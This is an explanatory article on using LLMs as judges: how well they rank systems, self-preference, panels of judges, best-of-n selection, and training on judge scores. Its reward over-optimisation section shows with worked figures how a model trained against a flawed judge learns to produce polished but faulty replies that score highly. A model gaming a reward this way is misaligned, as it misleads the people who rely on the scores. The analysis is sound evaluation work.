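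Flash-Lite's results are the best argument in the study for ranking with judges. It was wrong about three votes in ten, roughly, yet it picked the system voters preferred in 22 of 23 pairs. It and Haiku also needed fewer comparisons than people. On those 22 pairs, 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce the voters' preference at least 95% of the time, while people needed at least 50 votes on eight of the 23 pairs. Even 100 verdicts weren't enough on 8 pairs for Opus, 6 for Sonnet and 16 for Luna.

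Among the three cheap judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, requiring two from different companies to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All the improvement came from removing Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree changed nothing, because both were wrong about the same pair. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna gave an answer for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those were right. Haiku or Flash-Lite alone would have given 22 correct answers.

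Without human votes, a team couldn't tell whether it had chosen a pair of judges like Haiku and Flash-Lite or one like Haiku and Luna. If two judges often disagree, at least one is unreliable, but judges that agree may be making the same mistake.

The results depend heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or that setting caused its poor results. They also dropped a sixth judge after seeing results from the three Anthropic judges, for what they say were logistical reasons. Each battle has only one user's vote, so when a judge disagrees with it, the judge may be wrong, or the user may have preferred an answer most people would think is worse. The votes also measure what users liked rather than what was correct, so the study doesn't show that Haiku is a more accurate judge than the larger Opus.

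### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than their quality justifies. It is especially a problem in rankings because the companies that build the strongest judges also build many of the systems people want to compare.

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore uses an independent rating of each answer's quality, for instance from people, and checks whether the judge scores its own answers higher than others of the same quality. It tests nine judges this way on more than 5,000 answers rated by experts. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. They found that capability was often unrelated to low self-preference, and that more capable models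 sometimes showed more self-preference. Switching to a more capable judge may therefore not reduce the bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that some of what researchers call self-preference is ordinary error. Suppose the right answer to a maths question is 37, but the judge works it out as 42. It will then probably prefer an answer of 42 to one of 37. This would look like self-preference if the judge had written the 42 answer, but it might prefer that answer just as strongly if another model had written it. Roytburg and colleagues estimate that accounting for questions the judge itself got wrong could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%.

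A judge may give its own model credit for wrong answers either because it favours its own style or because it makes the same mistakes. Both causes do the same damage to a ranking, but they need different remedies. Rewriting answers so that the judge can't recognize its own style might reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't correct mistakes the judge shares with the model.

Han and Kim's figures show how easily a team could misread a judge's apparent self-preference. Flash-Lite, a Google model, scored Google's systems 15.5 points higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 100, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, also scored them 12.6 points higher. Voters had ranked Google's two systems first and fourth, so both judges may have exaggerated a preference that people already had. The evidence of self-preference is stronger for Opus and Sonnet, which scored systems from Anthropic, their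 own developer, 10.1 and 7.2 points higher than voters did, although voters had ranked Anthropic's three systems last. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. But Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher than voters did, so something about the answers themselves could also explain the difference.

Gera and colleagues also found some cases of self-preference, but the effect wasn't consistent when they gave the same model different judging prompts. In September 2026, the Arena team (formerly Chatbot Arena) found that most of the twelve models it tested as judges favoured their own answers and those of models from the same company. According to Han and Kim, the models judged 1,460 English battles from that year, and the team compared their verdicts with users' votes.

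The obvious precaution is to keep a judge from scoring its own company's systems. This would have removed 31% to 63% of the battles in Han and Kim's study, depending on the judge, and it isn't always enough. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour related "student" models, for example when the student was trained on text that the judge's model generated. A shop that fine-tunes its bot on GPT answers and then uses a GPT judge to compare it with a rival may have this problem even though OpenAI built neither bot. Li warns that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases.

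### Panels of judges

Another common precaution is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time.

Judges' mistakes seem to overlap a lot. In the Arena team's analysis, judges agreed with one another far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Han and Kim found that in 2,351 battles where all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

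These figures overstate how many mistakes the judges share, because every good judge disagrees with an odd vote. When Han and Kim compared whole systems, where odd votes average out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. The extra disagreement may therefore be largely noise from voters, though this study can't separate that noise from the judges' shared mistakes.

The evidence is better for tasks with more definite answers. Han and Kim cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested panels on whether one sentence follows from another. It found that panel members' errors were strongly correlated, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. If *n* judges are equally noisy and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their scores reduces the noise as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges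 would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two, as in the title. At that correlation, adding more judges could never bring the number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

A panel can still be useful to a team that doesn't know which judge to trust. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a τ of 0.78, worse than the best two judges but better than the five judges' average of 0.66. With a few hundred human labels, the team could probably have spotted Luna and left it out.

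Researchers have also tried to correct statistically for differences between judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) fits one model to the verdicts of 20 judges, strong and weak, so that the ranking can account for how they differ. Without human labels or known answers, however, a method like this has little evidence for detecting an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

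### Why more score levels can reverse a ranking

A judge that only passes or fails answers will rank systems correctly if it is better than chance and treats every system alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a correct ranking is no longer guaranteed when the judge uses three or more score levels.

Suppose replies are truly worth 1, 2 or 3 points. The judge's average score is 1.0 for 1-point replies, 2.6 for 2-point replies and 3.0 for 3-point replies. These averages are in the right order and don't depend on which bot wrote the reply. All of bot X's replies are worth 2, so its true average is 2.0. For bot Y, 40% are worth 1 and 60% are worth 3, so its true average is 2.2.

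The judge gives X an average of 2.6 and Y an average of 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.2. It ranks X higher, although Y is better on the scale the shop chose. The judge scores mediocre replies too high, and all of X's replies are mediocre. A team that uses a five-point scale should therefore check the judge's average score at each level against people's, because a consistent judge can still rank systems wrongly.

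### Closely matched systems

The systems that teams usually compare, such as two versions of one bot, are much more alike than those in a public ranking. Good results on a wide range of systems are weak evidence of how well a judge can rank such similar ones. Suppose ten systems form five closely matched pairs, with large differences between the pairs. A judge that detects every large difference but guesses at random within each pair would get 40 of the 45 comparisons right and, on average, half of the other five. Its average τ would be 0.89, as high as that of Haiku and Flash-Lite.

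*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that popular benchmarks agree much less with Chatbot Arena's ranking when the systems being compared are close. AlpacaEval has a judge compare each system's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's answers, and reports how often the system wins. The version that corrects for answer length had a τ of 0.87 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. For pairs of systems less than 2 points apart, a typical improvement in recent papers, τ fell to 0.20. Ignoring ties, this means AlpacaEval ordered about 60% of those pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena, compared with 50% for guessing. τ fell from 0.77 to 0.21 for Arena-Hard and from 0.81 to 0.38 for MixEval.

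Some of this drop has nothing to do with the judge. At a win rate near 50%, testing on 805 prompts gives each system's score a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The human ranking is also less certain for systems that are nearly equal. Whatever the cause, a researcher who reports a 2-point gain can't cite the overall τ of 0.87 as evidence that the gain is real.

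*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same criticism of research on search engines, warning that adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), also about search, recommends reporting agreement on single items alongside the ranking correlation, since a good ranking can hide disagreement on those items. For the shop, the most useful check is to have people compare a few pairs of bots that differ about as much as the versions it normally chooses between.

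### What a single rating leaves out

Leaderboards often turn pairwise verdicts into one rating per system with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

The model then finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts. This lets a leaderboard rank two systems that were never compared directly, provided comparisons with other systems link them, but it assumes that one number per system is enough to describe its strength.

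The system with the higher rating is often not the better choice for a particular use. Suppose a shop is comparing two customer service bots, and bot X beats bot Y on 70% of refund questions but only 40% of delivery questions. If the test has equal numbers of both, X wins 55% of the time and gets the higher rating. But if 80% of the shop's customers ask about deliveries and the rest ask about refunds, Y would win 54% of the time. Ratings based on wins also don't measure how much better the winning reply was, so a bot can win most comparisons with slightly clearer wording even if it occasionally promises a customer thousands of pounds by mistake.

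The choice of opponent also affects the ranking. If a reference model beats both X and Y every time, both get a win rate of zero, even if X is clearly better than Y. Xu and colleagues rebuilt the Arena ranking from human votes, using only battles against one reference model at a time. They tried ten reference models, and none gave a ranking whose τ with the official ranking was above 0.6. Each of these rankings used far fewer votes than the official one, which probably explains part of the difference.

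First place in a ranking can depend on very few verdicts. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM Research found that removing 2 of 57,477 human votes changed which model came first on Chatbot Arena. With LLM judges, it took 9 of 49,938. On MT-Bench, which uses carefully written questions and expert raters, it took 92 of 3,355. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing a few at random would rarely have this effect. If a handful of verdicts would change the shop's choice of bot, its staff should read those conversations before trusting the ranking.

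## Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt

The shop's support bot could write four drafts for each customer, have a judge score them, and send the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-*n* selection, here with *n* = 4. It can improve a bot without retraining it if the drafts differ in quality and the judge can tell which are better.

A judge that ranks bots well may still be poor at picking the best response to a single prompt. Its mistakes can average out when it ranks bots over many replies, but here each wrong pick gives a customer a worse reply.

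### How a judge can score well and choose badly

Suppose the bot writes two drafts for each of three messages.

| Customer's message | True quality of the two drafts | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| "Can I get a refund?" | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.60 |
| "Why was I charged twice?" | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.30 |

Across the six drafts, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.92 with true quality. Yet the judge prefers the worse draft every time.

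To see why, split each score into the average for its prompt and a remainder. The first draft about the missing order has a true quality of 0.85 + 0.05 and a judge score of 0.85 − 0.05. The judge gets every prompt average exactly right and every remainder backwards. The correlation between the two sets of remainders is the within-prompt correlation, which here is −1. The overall correlation combines both kinds of agreement:

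overall correlation = √(*b*ⱼ × *b*ᵣ) × between-prompt correlation + √(*w*ⱼ × *w*ᵣ) × within-prompt correlation

Here *b*ⱼ and *b*ᵣ are the shares of variance between prompts in the judge's scores and the reference scores, and *w*ⱼ and *w*ᵣ are the shares within prompts. In the example, 96% of the variance in each set of scores is between prompts, so the overall correlation is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92.

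Selection depends only on how each response's score differs from the average score for its prompt. Adding 0.3 to the score of every response to one prompt raises that average, but the same response still ranks first.

### Ties and recovery

Suppose four drafts for one message have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the customer gets a draft with an average quality of 0.74.

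Recovery measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judge achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

The judge that ties all four drafts has a recovery of zero. A judge that tied only the best two would make picks averaging 0.80, for a recovery of 37%. A judge that put the 0.70 draft first and the 0.90 draft second, and ordered the other two correctly, would get five of the six pairs right. But it would send the 0.70 draft, which is worse than a random pick would be on average, so its recovery would be −27%.

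Recovery doesn't measure how large the possible improvement is. If all four drafts were worth between 0.68 and 0.70, even 100% recovery would hardly justify writing and judging them.

### What Landesberg found

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four ordinary responses from Llama models. A judge scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its picks with stored reference scores.

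The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27 and recovery was 21%. The judge picked the response with the highest reference score 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Other figures in the study imply that perfect selection would have improved the average response by roughly 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the judge's selections improved it by about 0.02.

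About 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. By the formula above, within-prompt agreement contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that could not tell apart responses to the same prompt could still have reached a correlation of 0.41.

Ties made selection harder. The judge could use any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 values and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. When the scores differed, the judge ordered 67.6% of those pairs correctly. With ties broken at random, it ordered 55.2% of all pairs correctly.

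Better judges did better on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for all five. The two are equal when scores are normally distributed and there are no ties. If the within-prompt correlation is 0.4, a draft that the judge scores one standard deviation above its prompt's average is expected to be 0.4 standard deviations better than that prompt's average draft. Picking the highest-scoring draft therefore gives 40% of the improvement from picking the best one.

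Real scores can depart far from this rule. When Landesberg used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, GPT-4.1 nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of only 2%. A judge can have a positive correlation because it identifies the worst response, yet still fail to identify the best. Landesberg suggests that choosing among four responses becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is a rough guide at most, since the same calculation implies that 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, and the main judge fell short of 25% with a correlation of 0.27.

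Easy comparisons inflate these measures, just as they inflate agreement. The dataset also had a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including these responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at choosing among ordinary responses.

### Where the reference scores came from

Landesberg takes the reference scores from an earlier dataset and doesn't say who or what produced them. The prompts and the five sets of responses match those of Landesberg and Narayan, who used GPT-5 as the reference rater, so the scores are probably GPT-5's. If so, the 21% measures how well a judge finds the response that GPT-5 scored highest, and it could be higher or lower with human ratings.

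It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5, run at temperature 0, but one would expect a model to agree with its own earlier scores better than 0.27, especially as GPT-5.2 reached 0.70. In a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8%. The main judge's scores may have come from the earlier study, which used the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, but Landesberg doesn't make this clear.

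None of this affects the algebra, which holds for any judge and any reference. It does mean that the 21% figure doesn't show how well a GPT-5 judge typically performs or how much customers would gain.

The reference scores are also noisy, because Landesberg and Narayan ran GPT-5 at temperature 1.0 and scored each response once. This noise affects the small differences between responses to the same prompt much more than the large differences between prompts. It also makes the best response look better than it is, because the highest of four noisy scores is often too high by chance. This exaggerates the possible improvement and makes the judge's recovery look too low. Single human ratings would cause the same problem.

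A test with objective answers gives independent evidence of weak selection. On 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, marked correct or incorrect, a judge had an overall correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%. The two correlations were closer here because only 30% of the variance in correctness came from differences between problems. Selection was much stronger on RewardBench 2, a newer set of test responses, where recovery was 86.7%.

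### Comparing drafts directly

One remedy for ties is to have the judge compare responses in pairs. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs whose responses already had separate scores.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, with ties counted as coin tosses | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery when choosing between two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison nearly always gave a verdict, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right. So the judge could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised both recovery figures. The judge's identity is also uncertain, and if a weaker model produced the separate scores, part of the improvement came from using a better model.

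Direct comparison is less clearly useful for choosing among four drafts, because they make six pairs and the shop needs a rule for turning six verdicts into one winner. In one analysis, Landesberg counted each response's wins, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. When judges compared all six pairs instead of scoring each draft separately, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and the judges used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to show that direct comparison is generally worse for four drafts, but the results are a good reason to test it before adopting it.

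Another option is to score each response several times and average the scores. In a trial on 500 prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts when each response was scored once, and on 29% when each was scored five times. Accuracy improved less, from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only when the top two responses had close scores achieved most of that improvement with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

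Calibration helps when estimating an average but not when choosing the best response. Landesberg and Narayan's basic calibration curve never reverses the order in which the judge ranks responses. Across the five judges in the table above, this kind of calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged.

The shop might also ask staff to choose when the judge is unsure. The gap between the top two scores is little help in finding those cases, because so many scores tied that the gap was zero for nearly every prompt. Landesberg got better results by asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals to a better rater captured 26% of the extra benefit that ideal targeting would have given over random targeting, compared with 5% when using the gap.

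Landesberg considers overall correlation often appropriate for comparing whole models across many prompts, alongside checks for bias between the models. For choosing among responses to one prompt, Landesberg asks for within-prompt correlation, tie rates and recovery.

### The same judge under a different rule

So far the highest score has always won. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, kept the judge and the candidate answers fixed and changed the rule for choosing an answer. They tested four rules:

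- Return the first answer.
- Return the most common answer.
- Return the judge's favourite.
- Return the most common answer unless the evidence supports only an alternative.

For questions about documents, the evidence rule returns the most common answer if its exact words appear in the documents. If they don't, it returns the judge's favourite answer if that one's exact words appear. If neither appears, a model derives a new answer, and the rule returns that one if it appears in the documents. Otherwise, it returns the most common answer.

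The judge was DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small model. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Rule | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, final 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
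| Evidence rule | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that containing a judge's errors by limiting what it may overrule takes fewer resources than improving its scores. Their results only partly support this. On the maths problems, the evidence rule ignores the judge's choice and returns a newly derived answer if that answer passes a check. Its results there therefore show the value of solving the problem again, which takes an extra model call.

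The results on the final 30 questions are the most striking and the least certain. The judge's favourite was right on 3, the most common answer on 6, and the evidence rule's choice on 8. The evidence rule kept the most common answer 22 times, switched to the judge's favourite 4 times and switched to a new answer 4 times, so the two extra correct answers could have come from either kind of switch. It never replaced a correct common answer with a wrong one, but the most common answer was correct on only six questions.

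Limiting when a judge can replace the first response is sound in principle, though the evidence is thin. Suppose a customer service bot's first draft is right for 80 of 100 customers. If the judge can choose any draft, it fixes 8 wrong replies and spoils 10 right ones, which leaves 78 right. If it can replace a first draft only when the draft's refund deadline contradicts the written policy, then with the same scores it fixes 5 and spoils 1, which leaves 84 right.

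The check has to suit the task. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently and accepts wrong answers that happen to appear in the documents. Support replies rarely match word for word, so the shop couldn't use the most common reply as its default, but it could use the first draft.

### The audit before deployment

The shop should test the whole selector, including its rule for ties and overrides, on the choices it will actually face:

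1. Take a random sample of customer messages and have the bot write four drafts for each, with the settings it will use for customers. Leave out deliberately bad drafts.
2. Have two employees independently score every draft without seeing the judge's scores. Use one employee's scores to pick the best draft and the other's to measure the quality of every pick. A lucky score then can't inflate the possible improvement, and 100% recovery means choosing as well as an employee.
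3. Run the selector and calculate recovery and the actual gain in quality. Use the employee's scores for this, because selection inflates the judge's score for the winning draft.
4. Compare the result with simpler rules, such as sending the first draft or the longest one.
5. Count how often the selector replaces a faulty first draft with a sound one, and how often it does the reverse.
6. If recovery is low, look at the ties and the within-prompt correlation. With many ties, direct comparison or repeated scoring may help. With few ties and a low correlation, the shop probably needs a different judge.

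The margin of error depends mainly on the number of messages, not the number of drafts. Landesberg's 5,000 prompts gave a margin of about 2 percentage points on recovery. If the shop's data are similarly noisy, 200 messages would give about 11 points and 24 messages about 32. Landesberg's pilot used 24 prompts with four drafts from a single model, as in the shop's case, and found a recovery of 2.2%. A sample that small hardly distinguishes a useless judge from a fairly useful one. With 200 messages, a measured recovery of 20% would mean a true value between about 9% and 31%. The shop could then reject a selector that needed 50% recovery to pay for the extra drafts, but it couldn't choose between two judges that differed by a few points.

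## Training a model on the judge's scores

When the shop's bot writes four drafts and the judge picks one, the bot stays the same. The shop could instead use the judge's scores to retrain the bot, so more of its first drafts are good. An error in those scores can then change how the bot answers everyone.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. With an LLM judge, one round works like this:

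1. The bot writes several replies to a customer's message, say eight.
2. The judge scores each reply, and the score is the reward.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight.
4. It adjusts the bot so that replies above the average become more likely and replies below it less likely.

The bot then writes new replies to other messages, and the cycle repeats. A reward model trained on human preferences can replace the judge in step 2.

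Many teams also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For each reply the retrained bot writes, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average the results. Training tries to maximize

average reward − λ × KL divergence

where a larger λ keeps the bot closer to where it started.

### Why a good validation result can expire

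Suppose that before training, 70% of the bot's replies are sound, 29% are plainly faulty, and 1% have a fault that the judge misses because the reply is well written. The judge gives the sound replies 0.8, the plainly faulty ones 0, and the well-written faulty ones 1. If the shop counts any score above 0.5 as a pass, the judge agrees with staff on 99% of replies and catches 97% of the faulty ones.

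The bot that maximizes the formula above has a known form. It multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is what happens as the shop weakens the penalty:

| | Sound | Plainly faulty | Fault overlooked | Judge's average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.57 | 0 |
| λ = 0.2 | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
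| λ = 0.1 | 90.4% | under 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| λ = 0.05 | 56.2% | under 0.1% | 43.8% | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| λ = 0.025 | 2.3% | under 0.1% | 97.7% | 1.00 | 4.40 |

Training works well when the penalty weight λ is 0.2. With a weaker penalty, the judge's average score keeps rising while the bot's replies get worse, until nearly all of them are faulty.

The judge did not change, and the validation result was correct for the replies the shop had sampled. But a sample of 200 would have included only about two of the well-written faulty replies, and training makes those replies more common. After training, the judge catches only one fault in six even at its best setting, because most of the remaining faults are of a kind it can't detect.

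*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines reward over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the reward used for training lowers the true reward.

### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall with models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

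The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that this formula fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

For best-of-*n* selection, the formula was *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*). In both formulas, α reflects how much quality the model gains by moving, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

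Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × *d*. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at *d* = 4.5, with a gain of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to 10.3 and raises the gain to 3.1, so a modest reduction in β allows much more training before quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β changed smoothly with size, and that larger reward models gave better results.

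Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance in their experiments. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

The formulas describe one model's scores for another's output, and nobody checked the curves against fresh human ratings. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Still, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted GPT-4's verdicts on models trained directly on preference pairs, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the curve depends on the number of preference labels.

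### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Over-optimisation is a reason to want an accurate judge, but accuracy alone doesn't make a judge's scores useful for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward can rank every pair of responses correctly and still barely improve the model trained on it.

Suppose the bot answers a message with replies A, B and C equally often, and almost never with gibberish. The shop can choose between two rewards.

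| Reply | True quality | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reward 1 orders all six pairs correctly, while Reward 2 reverses B and C and gets five right. But nearly all of Reward 1's range separates gibberish from everything else, which doesn't help train a bot that doesn't write gibberish.

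Reward variance is the variance of the rewards across the replies the bot actually produces to a prompt. For A, B and C it is about 0.00007 with Reward 1 and 0.096 with Reward 2. In the simplest model of training, each reply has one adjustable number, and a training step changes that number by the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. One step then raises the bot's average quality by about 0.0007 with Reward 1 and 0.02 with Reward 2, about thirty times as much. Reward 2's mistake does no harm at this stage because B is exactly as good as the bot's average reply.

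Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to (average reward variance)^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The best reward also depends on the starting model, because the same reward may give clearly different scores to one model's typical replies but nearly identical scores to another's.

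The result also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a popular one, divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. This would remove the difference in scale between the two rewards, and the model would then learn slightly faster from Reward 1 (0.082 per step compared with 0.065). This scaling can't help when the judge gives every reply the same score, and it amplifies any noise in scores that are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, but the effect in my example depends on unscaled rewards.

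The main experiment compared several rewards for training a 2.8-billion-parameter model, including one that ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. A separate reward model defined true quality. The perfectly accurate reward improved true quality much more slowly than rewards that ordered only 59% to 66% of the model's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of them designed to show the effect, so their exact size means little. With longer training, the less accurate rewards stopped improving true quality sooner and could start to reduce it, so accuracy matters more the longer a team trains.

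Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, extended the theory to individual errors. An undeserved low score makes little difference if the model rarely writes the response. It can even help if the response is mediocre and the model writes it often, because the model might otherwise settle on that response and take a very long time to find a better one. All of these errors count equally against the judge in an agreement figure.

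### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

Teams often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. In most of its benchmark, a reward model has to find the one correct response among four. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, and measured the results on nine tests of skills such as coding. Before this training, Tulu 3 averaged 54.1 on those tests.

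| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Tulu 3 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts, decent scores | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on a different Llama model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but it didn't help choose among the decent ones. Across the nine in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and final result is about −0.26. The reward model with the highest score barely changed Tulu 3's performance, probably because it was built on a different model from the one being trained.

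The first row is also good evidence that training on a learned reward can bring real improvement. A gain of about 6 points on tests that the reward model doesn't grade can't come simply from learning to get high scores from that model. The figures are somewhat inflated because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) over a range of settings. A simpler method that trained directly on the same kind of preference data reached 60.3, so using a reward model added little to what that method achieved.

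The same benchmark predicted best-of-*n* results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Best-of-*n* selection only requires ranking existing responses correctly, but training also depends on the gaps between scores and on the new responses the model writes as it trains.

Other studies mostly agree. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better results, but that results varied considerably among reward models with similar accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. More encouragingly, *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that did well on its hard pairs, where the better answer has the less attractive style, produced models that relied less on style. A benchmark may predict a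 specific effect of training better than it predicts overall quality.

Shang and colleagues modified accuracy so that a wrong ranking does not count as an error if the reward model scores all the worse responses below the current average for the model being trained. In that case, training still makes the model less likely to produce those responses. With 13 reward models and four language models, this measure usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

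### LLM judges as rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar test with judges that answer in text. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter "Gold" judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to decide which story was better. Gold matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce Gold's verdicts. "Thinking" judges reasoned before answering, while "Answer-Only" judges gave just the verdict. The researchers used each judge to train a story-writing model by having the judge choose between pairs of the model's new stories.

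Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but Answer-Only judges produced the model with the higher peak rating from Gold in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap was 126 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on wins and losses. More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One Thinking judge produced a better writing model when it matched 79.2% of Gold's verdicts than it did later, when it matched 82.3%.

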